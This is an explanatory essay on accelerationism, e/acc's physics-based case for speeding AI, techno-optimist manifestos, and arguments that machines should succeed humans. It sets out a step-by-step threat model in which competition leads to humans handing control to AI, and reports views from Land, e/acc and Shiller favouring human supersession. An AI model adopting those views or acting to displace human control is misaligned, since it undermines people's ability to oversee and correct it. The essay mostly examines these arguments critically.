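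But the proof is weak. A value is not mistaken now merely because nobody will hold it one day, just as a friendship is not worthless because it ends. The existence of a greater intelligence does not settle what matters either. Land may be right that humans are not the centre of the universe, but people can accept that and still prefer to go on living.

Land offers little practical advice. Since 2012 he has been a leading figure in neo-reaction, an online movement against democracy, and has favoured authoritarian city-states run by computers. But accelerationism itself leaves almost no time to decide what to do. *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) predicts that people will be too slow to deal with the question coherently. Patheos' *Christianity and Christchurch* (2019) quotes a later passage of Land's essay, in which humanity finally announces that it must do something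 and accelerationism replies, "You're finally saying that now?"

In the 2025 interview, Land told Sobchak that people can't command the process but can "move with it". He called this "alignment", by which he meant humans going along with the machine, not the other way round. He holds most firmly to the claim that supersession is inevitable. If it is, urging people to speed it up can achieve very little.

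### Accelerating for human ends

The critic Benjamin Noys, not Land himself, called Land's philosophy accelerationism. Noys used the word in a 2010 book to criticise theorists who wanted to radicalise capitalism on the principle of "the worse the better". Some of the people who then took up the word were on the left.

Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published their *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* in 2013. They agreed with Land that the left should stop being nostalgic about technology, but thought he had confused speed with acceleration. In their view, capitalism moved fast without going anywhere new, producing minor improvements to consumer goods while holding back what technology could do. They wanted to take over its machines, logistics and software and use them for planned social ends, above all to automate work so that people could do less of it. Their line "The future must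 be cracked open once again" is an epigraph in Simon O'Sullivan's *Accelerationism, Hyperstition and Myth-Science*.

So left accelerationists want to speed up technology and leave capitalism behind, for the benefit of humans. They disagree with Land about whether technology can be separated from capitalism. If a company filled a warehouse with robots, Srnicek and Williams would say that the same robots could shorten everybody's working day. Land's argument suggests that an owner who used them that way would lose to a competitor who used them to cut costs. That is a serious problem for a single firm. Laws on working hours, which many countries have, bind all the firms in a country at once, but competition between countries is harder to deal with.

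Far-right terrorists use the word "accelerationism" in a different sense, for killing people to provoke social collapse and clear the way for a white ethnostate. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 used it this way in his manifesto.

### The e/acc argument, step by step

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in May 2022 with a newsletter by four pseudonymous Twitter users. The name is a play on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists fear that AI could wipe out humanity. The best known of the four calls himself Beff Jezos. In December 2023 *Forbes* identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

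The founders set out their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), a list of points on Jezos's newsletter. It uses two terms from physics. Free energy is energy that can still do work, and entropy is, roughly, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements fit what we can observe. Using free energy up produces entropy. Their main argument has five steps:

1. Matter with energy flowing through it tends to rearrange itself so as to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy. The founders take this from the physicist Jeremy England, who calls it dissipative adaptation, and conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become better at it.
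2. Living things replicate because more copies do this faster. Evolution is a special case of the same principle.
3. Intelligence is a quicker version of it, since a creature that notices patterns finds more resources. States, companies and markets do the same on a larger scale, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
4. The universe is therefore biased towards futures with larger and more intelligent civilisations.
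5. People should help this along. They should also have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life".

A footnote to the third step credits Land, and the founders also use his phrase "technocapital singularity" for the end point of the process. But while Land describes the loop as an invader, they describe it as something to have "faith" in.

A second argument in the *Notes*, against regulation, relies on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when fitness varies more. If every animal leaves the same number of young, selection can't raise the average. The founders infer that societies need variety too, and that officials suppress it. They add that officials can't understand a chaotic economy well enough to control it, and that errors at the top of a hierarchy spread downwards.

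Much of this is a familiar case for free markets that does not depend on the thermodynamics. Fisher's theorem adds less than it appears to, because fitness in the theorem means reproductive success, and what reproduces best may not be what anyone wants. A virus with plenty of variation, for example, also adapts quickly. Even if markets outperform planners, it does not follow that markets should be free to replace their participants.

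### What England's bound says

The physics behind the first step is real, and its most exact statement is the inequality in England (2013), *Statistical physics of self-replication*. In the form that Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, gives, it reads:

β⟨ΔQ⟩ + ln[π(II→I)/π(I→II)] + ΔS_int ≥ 0

The symbols I and II stand for two conditions that an observer can tell apart. For example, condition I could be a dish of nutrients with one bacterium in it, and condition II the same dish later, with two bacteria and less food.

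- ⟨ΔQ⟩ is the average heat that the dish releases into its surroundings on the way from I to II. The factor β is 1 divided by the temperature (times Boltzmann's constant), so β⟨ΔQ⟩ is the entropy that the surroundings gain.
- π(I→II) is the probability that a dish starting in condition I is in condition II after a set time. π(II→I) is the probability of the return journey in the same time. Here the new bacterium would have to turn back into food, so the ratio is minute and its logarithm is a very large negative number.
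- ΔS_int is the change in the entropy of the dish itself.

When the forward and return journeys are equally likely, the logarithm is zero and the inequality becomes the ordinary second law of thermodynamics, that total entropy does not fall. In every other case it helps to move the logarithm to the right-hand side:

β⟨ΔQ⟩ + ΔS_int ≥ ln[π(I→II)/π(II→I)]

The harder a process is to reverse, the more entropy it must produce. The inequality sets only a minimum on that entropy, so it does not imply that a process which releases more heat is more likely to occur.

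Two hypothetical processes illustrate the difference. Neither changes its internal entropy, and we measure heat in units of thermal energy, so β⟨ΔQ⟩ is dimensionless.

| | Process A | Process B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of happening in an hour | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of reversing in an hour | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Least heat the bound allows | 11.5 | 9.2 |
| Heat actually released | 12 | 50 |

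Both processes obey the bound. B releases about four times as much heat as A, but A happens ten times as often.

England's own examples support the same conclusion. In his 2012 preprint, he estimated the least heat that an *E. coli* bacterium could release while dividing, at about 85 units for each peptide bond (the links that hold its proteins together). The measured figure is 220, less than three times the minimum. England took this as a sign of the bacterium's efficiency, but he should have counted it as a failing if success meant releasing as much heat as possible.

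He also compared RNA and DNA. A self-copying RNA molecule with a doubling time of one hour must give off at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and the reaction that builds it supplies about 10, so it can copy itself. DNA is far more durable, with a half-life of some 30 million years against four years for RNA, so a copy is much less likely to be undone. This raises the minimum heat for copying at the same speed to 16 kilocalories per mole, more than the reaction can supply. DNA, which would need to dissipate more, therefore cannot compete at that speed, and England suggested that this may help explain why RNA came first.

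The reading most favorable to e/acc comes from Ruelle (2015), who takes England's physics seriously in *Biology and nonequilibrium* and notes that a replicator that dissipates more heat has the potential to grow faster. This is right, but dissipating more heat only raises the limit on how fast a replicator can grow. Dissipation alone doesn't cause replication, since an open oven also dissipates a lot of heat without making copies of itself.

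Even the ceiling may be too high to matter. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the inequality between I and II but rejects the usual inference from it to a limit on how fast living things grow and die. That inference assumes that a replicator decays back into the ingredients that made it, at a steady rate per individual. Kolchinsky proves that no replicator can both grow and decay in this way without breaking the laws of thermodynamics. Real bacteria die by turning into waste, which is a separate process with its own thermodynamics. Using their actual death rate in the formula anyway gives a minimum dissipation of 7.6 units for a dividing bacterium, less than the cell releases by breaking up a single molecule of ATP, its fuel. The true figure is about 330 billion units.

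### Dissipative adaptation is a better argument, but still not enough

A defender of e/acc can fairly object that the *Notes* cite dissipative adaptation, which goes beyond the 2013 bound. According to *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021), when a particular source of work drives a system, the most likely and longest-lasting states are those with a history of absorbing unusually large amounts of work and giving it off as heat. Unlike the bound, this claim compares one outcome with another.

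Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, derived the comparison. Take a system that starts in condition I and could end up in either II or III. In simplified notation, their result is:

ln[p(II)/p(III)] = Δln Ω + ln[r(II)/r(III)] + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Here p is the probability of reaching each outcome, and Δ denotes the difference between II and III. Ω measures how many microscopic arrangements each outcome covers, so disordered outcomes still have an advantage. The r terms are the probabilities of going back, which reflect how easily the system can reach each outcome. Ψ is the average heat released on the way, and Φ corrects for how much that heat varies from one occasion to the next.

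Their simplest model has three states in a row, with a particle in the middle and an equal barrier on each side. An outside force makes the left-hand state and its barrier rise and fall together. When the barrier is low, the particle can cross it more easily, and it gives off heat as it drops into the lowered state beyond. If the barrier's normal height is ten times the thermal energy, the particle jumps left about 27 times as often as right, averaged over a cycle. In this model, the more likely jump is the one that dissipates energy, which is the result e/acc relies on.

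But Perunov and colleagues had to build the model so that the particle was equally likely to return from either side, which they call a contrivance. Outside this special case, the other terms in the equation can easily outweigh the heat. They also state that maximising average dissipation alone does not predict the likely outcome, because large fluctuations can cancel the gain. Much of the heat in a driven system comes from cycles that return it to the same state.

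Marsh reports two further problems. First, under the theory, a path that absorbs work is more likely than the same path in reverse, but not necessarily more likely than a different path from the same starting point. Second, England and two colleagues found that absorbing work had carried a simulated chemical system to states that were less able to absorb work than the earlier ones, and so dissipated less. This finding, by the scientist the *Notes* cite, is a counterexample to their claim that the universe favours matter that gets ever better at capturing energy.

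Other physicists have looked for a general rule and not found this one. *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (Baiesi and Maes, 2017) gives examples from molecular motors, daily body clocks and the senses, all of which can work worse when they dissipate more. *A local-global principle for nonequilibrium steady states* (Calvert and Randall, 2023) explains why the word "exponentially" is misleading. In a system at equilibrium, states of lower energy are exponentially more likely, but away from equilibrium, where all life is, no property of a state predicts its likelihood in this way in general. A quantity called "rattling" comes close for a broad class of systems, but it is not the same as heat released, let alone intelligence.

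The equations do not support the step to intelligence. The Sun, which has no intelligence, radiates roughly twenty trillion times the power that human civilisation uses. A human body gives off thousands of times more heat per kilogram than the Sun, so e/acc could use that measure instead, but its founders would then need to explain why the universe tends towards more heat per kilogram rather than more total heat.

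### From what the universe does to what people should do

The founders conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe". Even if the physics were sound and intelligence did tend to spread, this wouldn't follow without a further premise about value, because, as Hume argued, facts about how things go don't imply how they ought to go. A reader made the same point under the post with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer. He explains that the universe wants her nutrients to return to the ecosystem, and spends the whole visit giving her scientific details about nitrogen and the like.

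Entropy would be a strange thing to value, since burning a forest produces plenty of it. The founders seem to sense this, because near the start of the *Notes* life turns free energy into entropy, but further down civilisation turns it into "utility". These are different goals, since a society that wasted most of its energy would produce a lot of entropy but little utility. Utility also has to be useful to somebody, and nothing in the physics indicates who that is.

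E/acc's best reply is to drop the will of the universe from the argument. The *Notes* describe life and intelligence as a "very special state of matter" that we should maintain, so a defender can start from the ordinary judgement that it is good for intelligent life to continue. The defender can then add the facts that most free energy lies beyond the solar system, that biological bodies are badly suited to going there, and that civilisations that stop adapting get overtaken. It follows that anyone who cares about intelligent life should want minds that can run on other materials. A doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking reasons in the same way, from something the patient already values and a fact about lungs. The cancer story also loses its force, because a tumour destroys the kind of thing the defender wants to preserve.

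This version of the argument is logically valid, and many people who dislike e/acc would accept its starting point. But it supports expansion much better than it supports haste. If the goal is to use the energy of other stars over the next billion years, taking an extra century to build AI carefully would use up one ten-millionth of that time, while a single fatal mistake would lose everything. So the case for maximum speed depends on the risk of such a mistake being tiny, or on delay itself being dangerous. E/acc's supporters generally think that the risk is negligible and that many competing AIs would contain it better than a government could, which may be right but doesn't follow from thermodynamics.

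The argument also depends on machine minds having whatever makes intelligent life worth preserving. The founders dismiss the worry about "zombie" intelligences, which would think without feeling anything, arguing that evolution would put such minds at a disadvantage. They offer no evidence for this and simply posit that consciousness appears once intelligence is great enough. If they are wrong, the process could fill the galaxy with machines that extract energy very well but benefit nobody, which would be a catastrophe by the defender's own standard.

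### Whether humans survive

Adherents of e/acc disagree about what should happen to people. In the *Notes*, the founders acknowledge that only "parts of e/acc (e.g. Beff)" consider themselves post-humanists. The post-humanists believe that "the light of consciousness/intelligence" must be "transduced" into non-biological materials to reach the stars. "Transduced" could mean that people upload their minds and in some sense make the journey themselves, or that new minds built by engineers replace them.

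The founders plainly accept that machines may replace humans, though they don't insist on it. They contrast e/acc with transhumanism, which they find too attached to the human form, and expect later generations to see that attachment as we see the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. They also argue that if earlier species had feared their evolutionary offshoots, humans would never have existed. That may well be true, but those species had no say, and it is hard to see why gratitude to them should oblige us to make way for our own successors.

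Many people who adopted the label wanted faster AI progress for more ordinary reasons. They expect it to cure diseases, end poverty and make energy cheap, and they expect humans to be around to benefit. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) uses Land's term "techno-capital" but says the techno-capital machine may be "the most pro-human thing there is". Verdon has said the aim is to help *human* civilisation climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. That is hard to reconcile with the *Notes*, unless "human civilisation" includes whatever humans build.

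Lê thinks that these followers have misread Land, because they keep his account of the machine but reject his conclusion that it has no reason to serve us. He has a point about Land. But people can accept part of a theory without accepting the rest, and a pro-human accelerationist who thinks Land was wrong about step four has not misunderstood him. Such a person still needs an answer to step two, though. If competition rewards whoever removes human judgement fastest, unrestricted competition is a poor way to keep humans in charge. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) addresses this problem by looking for a moral outlook that can face Land's arguments without giving up human agency.

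### The movement in 2026

E/acc has become harder to distinguish from the general outlook of the American technology industry. People could join simply by adding "e/acc" to a social-media profile, so nobody knows how many adherents it has or had. Figures close to it supported Donald Trump in the 2024 election. After returning to office, Trump announced the Stargate Project, which aims to invest up to 500 billion dollars in AI by 2029. This is much of what e/acc's supporters wanted, although a good part of it would probably have happened without their theory about entropy.

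Some of the interest has returned to Land. *The New Yorker*'s article describes the party in San Francisco in early 2026, where about a hundred people, mostly young men, came to hear him speak with the neo-reactionary writer Curtis Yarvin. Several of those who followed him outside afterwards worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or the image-generation company Midjourney, whose founder hosted the party. They asked him what the point of politics was if humanity was doomed, and whether to have children. The reporter was struck by how unsure they seemed about what they were building. On stage Land had agreed with Yarvin that nobody knows where things are going, and said that the world was "muddling through", a less dramatic view than the one he took in "Meltdown".

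He is also gloomier about acceleration than the people who now use the word. He told Sobchak that it "isn't progress" but "a kind of entropy with speed attached". E/acc's founders would agree that it combines entropy and speed, but they define progress as that combination.

At the party, the musician Grimes, who has long used accelerationist themes in her songs, asked Land whether people could turn self-improving machines towards human ends. She said she felt an urge to make it all stop and look at beauty instead. Land predicted that AI would change her mind about which was more beautiful.

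## Techno-optimism: technology as the remedy for human problems

The core of techno-optimism is the hope that new technology will make human lives better. This hope drew many people to e/acc and is common in industry and government. In 2019 the journalist Brad Stone asked Jeff Bezos, then the head of Amazon, what could stop climate change. Bezos answered that "you can invent your way out of any box" and that he was sure humanity would do it.

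### What a techno-optimist has to believe

In *Techno-Optimism* (2022), the philosopher John Danaher quotes Bezos as a classic example of a techno-optimist. He defines techno-optimism as a stance, meaning a set of beliefs and attitudes that someone maintains over time, that good does or will outweigh bad and that technology does much to bring this about. "Technology" here means everything a society invents and makes, so liking particular technologies, such as vaccines or mobile phones, isn't enough to make someone a techno-optimist.

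Optimists still have to decide whose good counts. It could be one person's, humanity's or that of everything in existence, and Danaher deliberately leaves room for people who expect the beneficiaries to be posthuman. They also have to choose a period, since someone can think that life is good now but about to get much worse. Transhumanists often think the reverse, because everybody alive today ages and dies. Finally, optimism comes in different strengths. Danaher gives three sample versions, and people can mix their parts:

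| Version | How far the good prevails | How sure this is | What technology contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | By a long way | Certain | All that is needed, and nothing else would do |
| Moderate | By a moderate amount | More likely than not | An important part |
| Weak | Slightly | Possible | An important part, but not a decisive one |

Peter Königs rejects Danaher's definition in a published reply because it requires a techno-optimist to think that technology makes the world good, when making it better might seem enough. It seems odd that a doctor who thinks life is mostly misery, but that medicine has halved the misery, would not count as a techno-optimist. Danaher defends the requirement by arguing that improvement alone isn't enough to justify optimism. If life were dreadful and everyone got an extra ice cream each week, things would be better, but nobody would have grounds for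 optimism. He thinks any rule about how large the improvement must be would be arbitrary unless it required the good to outweigh the bad.

An argument for any of these versions needs four premises: what the facts are or will be, which values to judge them by, that the good outweighs the bad on those values, and that technology is a key reason why. *Enlightenment Now* (2018), by the psychologist Steven Pinker, follows this structure, arguing that life expectancy, child mortality, poverty, disease and much else have improved greatly over 250 to 300 years. Using so many measures makes the premise about values harder to reject, because a critic who considers income a shallow measure probably still cares about child deaths.

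Critics make a stronger case when they dispute the facts. The first aluminium drinks cans, in the 1950s, weighed 85 grams, and by 2011 a can weighed 12.75 grams. Optimists take such figures as a sign that economies can grow while using fewer materials. But lighter cans save no aluminium if people buy about seven times as many, and critics reply that the total use of most resources keeps rising.

Strong optimism about the future has a worse problem, because nobody knows what people will invent. Danaher considers this objection almost unanswerable, though it counts equally against confident pessimism. He therefore defends only a modest optimism. He argues that technology could help the good to prevail, and that whether it does depends partly on what people do together. Believing that they can succeed makes people more likely to try, so he concludes that they should adopt the belief and act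 on it rather than wait for a good outcome.

The evidence for the third step comes from individuals. Patients with HIV or breast cancer who believed they could influence their outcomes tended to do better. Applying this finding to a whole civilisation is a large extrapolation. A patient's confidence is unlikely to hurt anyone else, but confidence might lead a civilisation to take a risk it would otherwise have avoided.

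Danaher also argues that inventions alone are not enough, since people can use them for good or ill. A society needs ways of choosing which ideas to build. Markets select for ideas that make money, elections for ideas that most people like, and regulators for ideas that comply with the rules, but none of them selects specifically for ideas that make the good prevail.

### Andreessen's manifesto

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen puts almost all his trust in the market. He co-founded the web-browser company Netscape and then the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

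He argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can keep growth going forever. He also believes that "everything good is downstream of growth", so in his view everything good depends on technology. As support, he lists problems that people solved with inventions, such as hunger (the Green Revolution), cold (indoor heating) and pandemics (vaccines). The list includes isolation, which he says the internet solved, though not everyone would agree.

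In all these cases people lived with a problem long enough to study it and try several remedies. The list is therefore poor evidence about a technology that might do irreparable damage the first time it goes badly wrong, as some people fear superintelligence could.

Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus to show that markets choose well among inventions. Nordhaus found that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, and Andreessen concludes that innovation in a market is philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio". But the figure measures how innovators and everyone else divide the gains. It doesn't count harm to people who never bought the product, so it can't show that whatever sells is beneficial.

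He calls AI a "universal problem solver" and says that slowing it down will cost lives, which he considers a form of murder. If AI cures diseases, delay does cost lives. But by the same standard, people who rush AI would be guilty of any deaths that a slower pace would have prevented, so the accusation can't determine how fast AI should be developed.

Andreessen is a strong optimist in Danaher's terms, because he believes that more technology can solve any material problem and that the "upward spiral" of markets and innovation never ends. Near the end of his manifesto, however, he quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who thinks people have a duty to be optimistic because the future is open. Deutsch's view is much closer to Danaher's modest optimism. Andreessen could reconcile the two by saying that the spiral continues only if nobody obstructs it, which would explain why he gives so much space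 to enemies.

Andreessen insists that the enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He describes a six-decade campaign of "demoralization" under names that include "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He also opposes central planning, monopolies, bureaucracy and the precautionary principle (holding back a technology until there is good evidence that it is safe). He says that his philosophy isn't political and that he isn't a utopian. Meyer (2023) disputes both claims in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and a list of enemies that includes socialism and "statism" seems clearly political. A more serious problem is that Andreessen mentions existential risk only as an opponent's slogan and never discusses whether an AI system could escape its owners' control.

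In place of references, Andreessen names 56 "patron saints". Many are economists or free-market writers, but the list also includes Ada Lovelace, Andy Warhol, Ray Kurzweil and John Galt, the hero of an Ayn Rand novel. Andreessen paraphrases the praise of struggle by another saint, Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian poet who founded Futurism. He also lists Nick Land and Beff Jezos. 404 Media noted that Andreessen had "e/acc" in his Twitter handle and echoed the movement's language about a battle between accelerationists and their opponents. The list doesn't show what he wants for humans, since it includes both Land, who thinks that nothing human will survive, and Julian Simon, who called people "the ultimate resource".

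Andreessen wants machines to serve humans, and writes that "All the machines work for us". He wants the human population to reach 50 billion or more and to settle other planets, which would be an unlikely goal for someone who hoped machines would replace us. He rejects a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because it would turn people into "zoo animals". He does look forward to close partnerships between people and machines, so the manifesto is compatible with some transformation of people. But the "Technological Supermen" in one of its headings are people with a technical education and practical skills.

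He asserts without argument that humans "will always be the masters of technology". He compares technology to lightning, which now works for us, though lightning has no plans of its own. He accepts that machines already make decisions for people, but replies that the resulting abundance gives people more freedom than they lose.

### Amodei, Buterin and Suleyman

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, imagines an AI system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed, and asks how much it would accelerate science. He argues that research would still be limited by things other than intelligence, because cells grow at their own pace, some experiments can't start until others finish, and the necessary data may not exist. He guesses that biologists' most important discoveries would come ten times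 as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten years, but he is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year. He hopes the results will include an end to most cancers, cures for most mental illness and lifespans of about 150 years.

He wants everybody to benefit, and would regard it as a terrible moral failure if the poorest countries did not. In his "dream scenario" their economies grow by 20% a year, and sub-Saharan Africa reaches China's current income per head in five to ten years. It would take the full ten, because growth of 20% a year from his starting figure of about $2,000 gives roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten.

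Amodei wants democratic governments to be in charge, and proposes that a coalition of democracies build up a lead in AI and deny rivals the chips they need. He sees no strong reason why AI should favour democracy by itself, and thinks the triumph of liberal democracy is perhaps not even likely, so people will have to fight for it. He is therefore modestly optimistic about politics, but more optimistic about medicine. He wrote about the dangers in a later essay, and Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found it entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements.

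Late in the 2024 essay, though, he considers how people will live once AI is so good and so cheap that they can no longer earn a living. One possibility he lists is an economy run by AI systems, which would give resources to humans based on what the systems judged worth rewarding. Those judgments would ultimately derive from human values. He warns that all his suggestions have many possible problems. In this one, humans would live on, probably in comfort, but they would have handed machines control over who gets what.

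Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published a 10,000-word essay called *My techno-optimism* in November 2023 in response to Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). He shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but thinks its direction matters as well as its amount. He calls his position d/acc, where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, ahead of ones that help them attack or dominate others. Better ventilation in public buildings, for example, would slow a pandemic without helping anyone to start one.

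Buterin wants the benefits and the power spread widely. Unchained quotes his complaint that both e/acc and its opponents have too many plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power". But he doubts that ordinary humans can stay in charge of a superintelligence. ForkLog quotes him calling the science-fiction arrangement in which such an AI submits to humans "an incredibly unstable balance". He expects that, unless a world government watches every small group with a computer, somebody will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than we do. He proposes that humans join with the machines, starting with devices that connect brains to computers. According to CryptoSlate, he would like a security-focused open-source movement to lead this work. Of all these optimists, Buterin comes closest to recommending that humans be superseded, because his plan keeps them in charge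 by transforming them into something not quite human.

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), who runs Microsoft's AI division, proposes AI that is "subordinate" and "controllable", with limits on what it may do by itself. Each system would mostly work in one field. His example is a Microsoft system that diagnosed 85% of a set of very difficult published medical cases, against about 20% for the best human doctors. He also hopes for cheap clean energy before 2040 and an AI companion for anyone who wants one. He wants everyone to benefit and humanity to remain "at the top of the food chain". Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that Suleyman told Semafor that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission".

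A collection of such systems would not be a superintelligence in the usual sense, since each would outdo people in only one field. So Suleyman would keep humans in charge mainly by not building machines that could displace them, which is sensible. But a companion that teaches people, organises their work and gives personal advice could hardly stay within one field. He also admits that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how to guarantee safety.

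Suleyman also says that Microsoft rejects talk of a race, but Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described the new team as a sign that the company meant to catch up in an expensive and crowded race. He concedes that less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely than the kind he wants to build.

### From competition to handover

That concession is the starting point of an argument that techno-optimism could end in supersession even if every techno-optimist wanted the opposite:

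1. Companies, armies and governments compete, and those that perform badly lose money, wars or elections.
2. As AI improves, it makes more and more decisions better, faster or more cheaply than people do, and human checks slow it down.
3. Organisations that drop the checks therefore beat those that keep them, and the practice spreads even if nobody likes it.
4. Eventually people can't take the decisions back, because they have lost the necessary skills and anyone who tries falls behind.
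5. A policy of maximum speed rules out the laws and agreements that could interrupt this process, so it ends with machines governing.

To illustrate the third step with invented numbers, suppose a bank lets an AI system decide on business loans and pays a person to check each decision. If a check costs $50 and a bad loan costs the bank $20,000, the reviewer has to stop at least one bad loan in every 400 decisions to cover the cost of checking. If the AI improves until the reviewer stops only one in 1,000, each $50 check saves the bank $20 on average, and a rival that drops the check can offer cheaper loans.

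Neither bank is being reckless, but L includes only the bank's own losses. If every bank does the same, few people will still know how to judge a loan, and society as a whole will bear that loss. The same reasoning applies to a general who wants a faster response to missiles, or to a minister who wants a shorter queue for benefits. None of this requires hostile machines or people who want machines in power.

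Optimists usually address fears about jobs first. In *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy*, published on Andreessen Horowitz's website, David George (2026) argues that the amount of work is not fixed, so more work for AI need not mean less for people. Marc Andreessen adds the principle of comparative advantage. Even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others, because doing everything themselves would take time from more valuable work. He concludes that a free market guarantees high employment whatever machines can do.

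The principle of comparative advantage doesn't determine how much the jobs pay. Suppose an AI system writes 100 reports an hour and an hour of its time costs $1. Each report then costs one cent, so a person who writes one report an hour can earn only one cent an hour. If chips are so scarce that an hour of AI time costs $1,000, the same person can earn $10 an hour. Comparative advantage therefore protects wages only while AI is expensive compared with what it produces, or while people can do something it can't. Amodei accepts the argument for the near future but thinks AI will eventually become too cheap and too capable for it to hold. Even if people keep their jobs, that doesn't mean they will be in charge.

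A better reply is that delegating a decision need not mean losing control. Passengers let a pilot fly the plane but can choose another airline, and shareholders let managers run the company but can dismiss them. A company whose machines treat customers badly will likewise lose them to a competitor. This works well where people can recognise a bad result and have an alternative, but less well for an army or in a market where most of the buyers are machines too.

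Competition also takes place within rules, and a government could require every bank to keep its human reviewers. Suleyman calls for coordination among companies and governments, and in 2026 several AI company leaders called for a slowdown. Andreessen can't easily use this reply, because he counts precaution and risk management among his enemies. Amodei's version is more hopeful. He thinks that competition tends to defeat itself, and that fairness and cooperation win in the long run because they draw people onto the same side. That may be true of human societies over centuries, but his plan for democracies relies on outcompeting their rivals first.

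The dispute therefore depends mainly on the fourth step, whether people could still take decisions back after delegating them. Optimists can accept the earlier steps, and Andreessen openly accepts that machines make decisions for us. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development work in August 2026 suggests that delegation can spread very quickly, but people were still supervising that work and could presumably have taken it back. The 1987 ozone agreement did bind every competitor, but no country stood to gain a military advantage by breaking it, whereas many governments see a military advantage in AI.

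The argument is a strong objection to developing technology as fast as possible without rules, which is roughly what Andreessen recommends, but it doesn't show that a handover to machines is inevitable. It is a weaker objection to Amodei's and Suleyman's proposals, which include a way to slow down but need rivals to accept one too. Buterin's proposal avoids the objection only by changing humans.

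A techno-optimist could also accept the conclusion but deny that it is bad. Danaher's definition requires the good to prevail, but it does not specify whose good. If machines can have lives worth living, a world they govern, or one where only they remain, might contain more good than ours.

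## The argument that machines ought to succeed us

Some people argue that machines ought to succeed us and that humans should make way. The best-known early statement of this view is *Mind Children* (1988), by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, and used an idea from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith to explain what would follow. Cairns-Smith had proposed that the first living things were clay crystals, which used carbon molecules as tools until the molecules could copy themselves and no longer needed the clay. Moravec thought that machines would stop depending on human genes in the same way. They would carry on human culture while people, like other aged parents, would "silently fade away". He was cheerful about this because he thought that very little need be lost.

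The philosopher Derek Shiller gave the view a more rigorous defence in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argues that once people can design creatures whose lives are much better than ours, we should arrange our own extinction so that the creatures can have our resources. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), has urged audiences since 2023 to welcome AI as humanity's successor. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella, who holds symposia on the subject, wants people to build a "worthy successor". TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes his definition of this as an entity with more capability, intelligence and ability to survive than all of humanity, and "(subsequently)" more moral value.

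These authors rely on three separate arguments. The first is that machines could live better lives than humans. The second is that machines are our children, and good parents are glad when their children outgrow them. The third is that machines will take over no matter what anyone does. Shiller uses only the first, while Sutton mixes all three.

### The argument from value

In its general form the argument runs as follows:

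1. What makes a life valuable is what a being can experience or do, not the species it belongs to.
2. Machines could have more of this than humans have.
3. More value is better, whoever has it.
4. So a world of such machines would be better than a human world.
5. So people should bring that world about, or at least not prevent it.

Most people already accept something close to the first premise. They think torturing a dog is wrong because the dog suffers, and they would think the same about torturing a friendly alien.

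Shiller supports the second premise by pointing out that evolution shaped humans to survive, not to be happy. We age, fall ill, want things we can't have and treat one another cruelly. He assumes that engineers will be able to give artificial minds every morally relevant trait of natural minds, including consciousness, and that leaving out the vices will be fairly easy. Such creatures could fall in love, write novels and enjoy mathematics while staying healthy forever. *Superhuman Moral Standing*, by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, considers the more radical possibility that some beings might have capacities we can't conceive of, as a sea turtle can't conceive of cryptocurrency. Those capacities might entitle them to a higher kind of moral consideration. That may be true, but nobody could check it before deciding whether to let such beings replace us.

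The most original part of Shiller's paper concerns the third premise and starts from a puzzle about future people. Suppose a country can either burn cheap coal for a century or conserve it. The choice affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations the two policies lead to entirely different populations. People born into the hotter world can't complain that burning coal made them worse off, because they would not otherwise exist. Almost everybody still thinks it would be wrong to damage the future for a small benefit now. Shiller argues that it is wrong because the country chose worse lives over better ones. The same reason then applies when people can choose much better lives with little sacrifice, whether or not those lives are human.

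He considers the reply that we have a duty not to make the future worse than it was going to be, but no duty to make it better. The reply works only if there is a fact about how the future was going to be, and there may be none when everything depends on what we choose.

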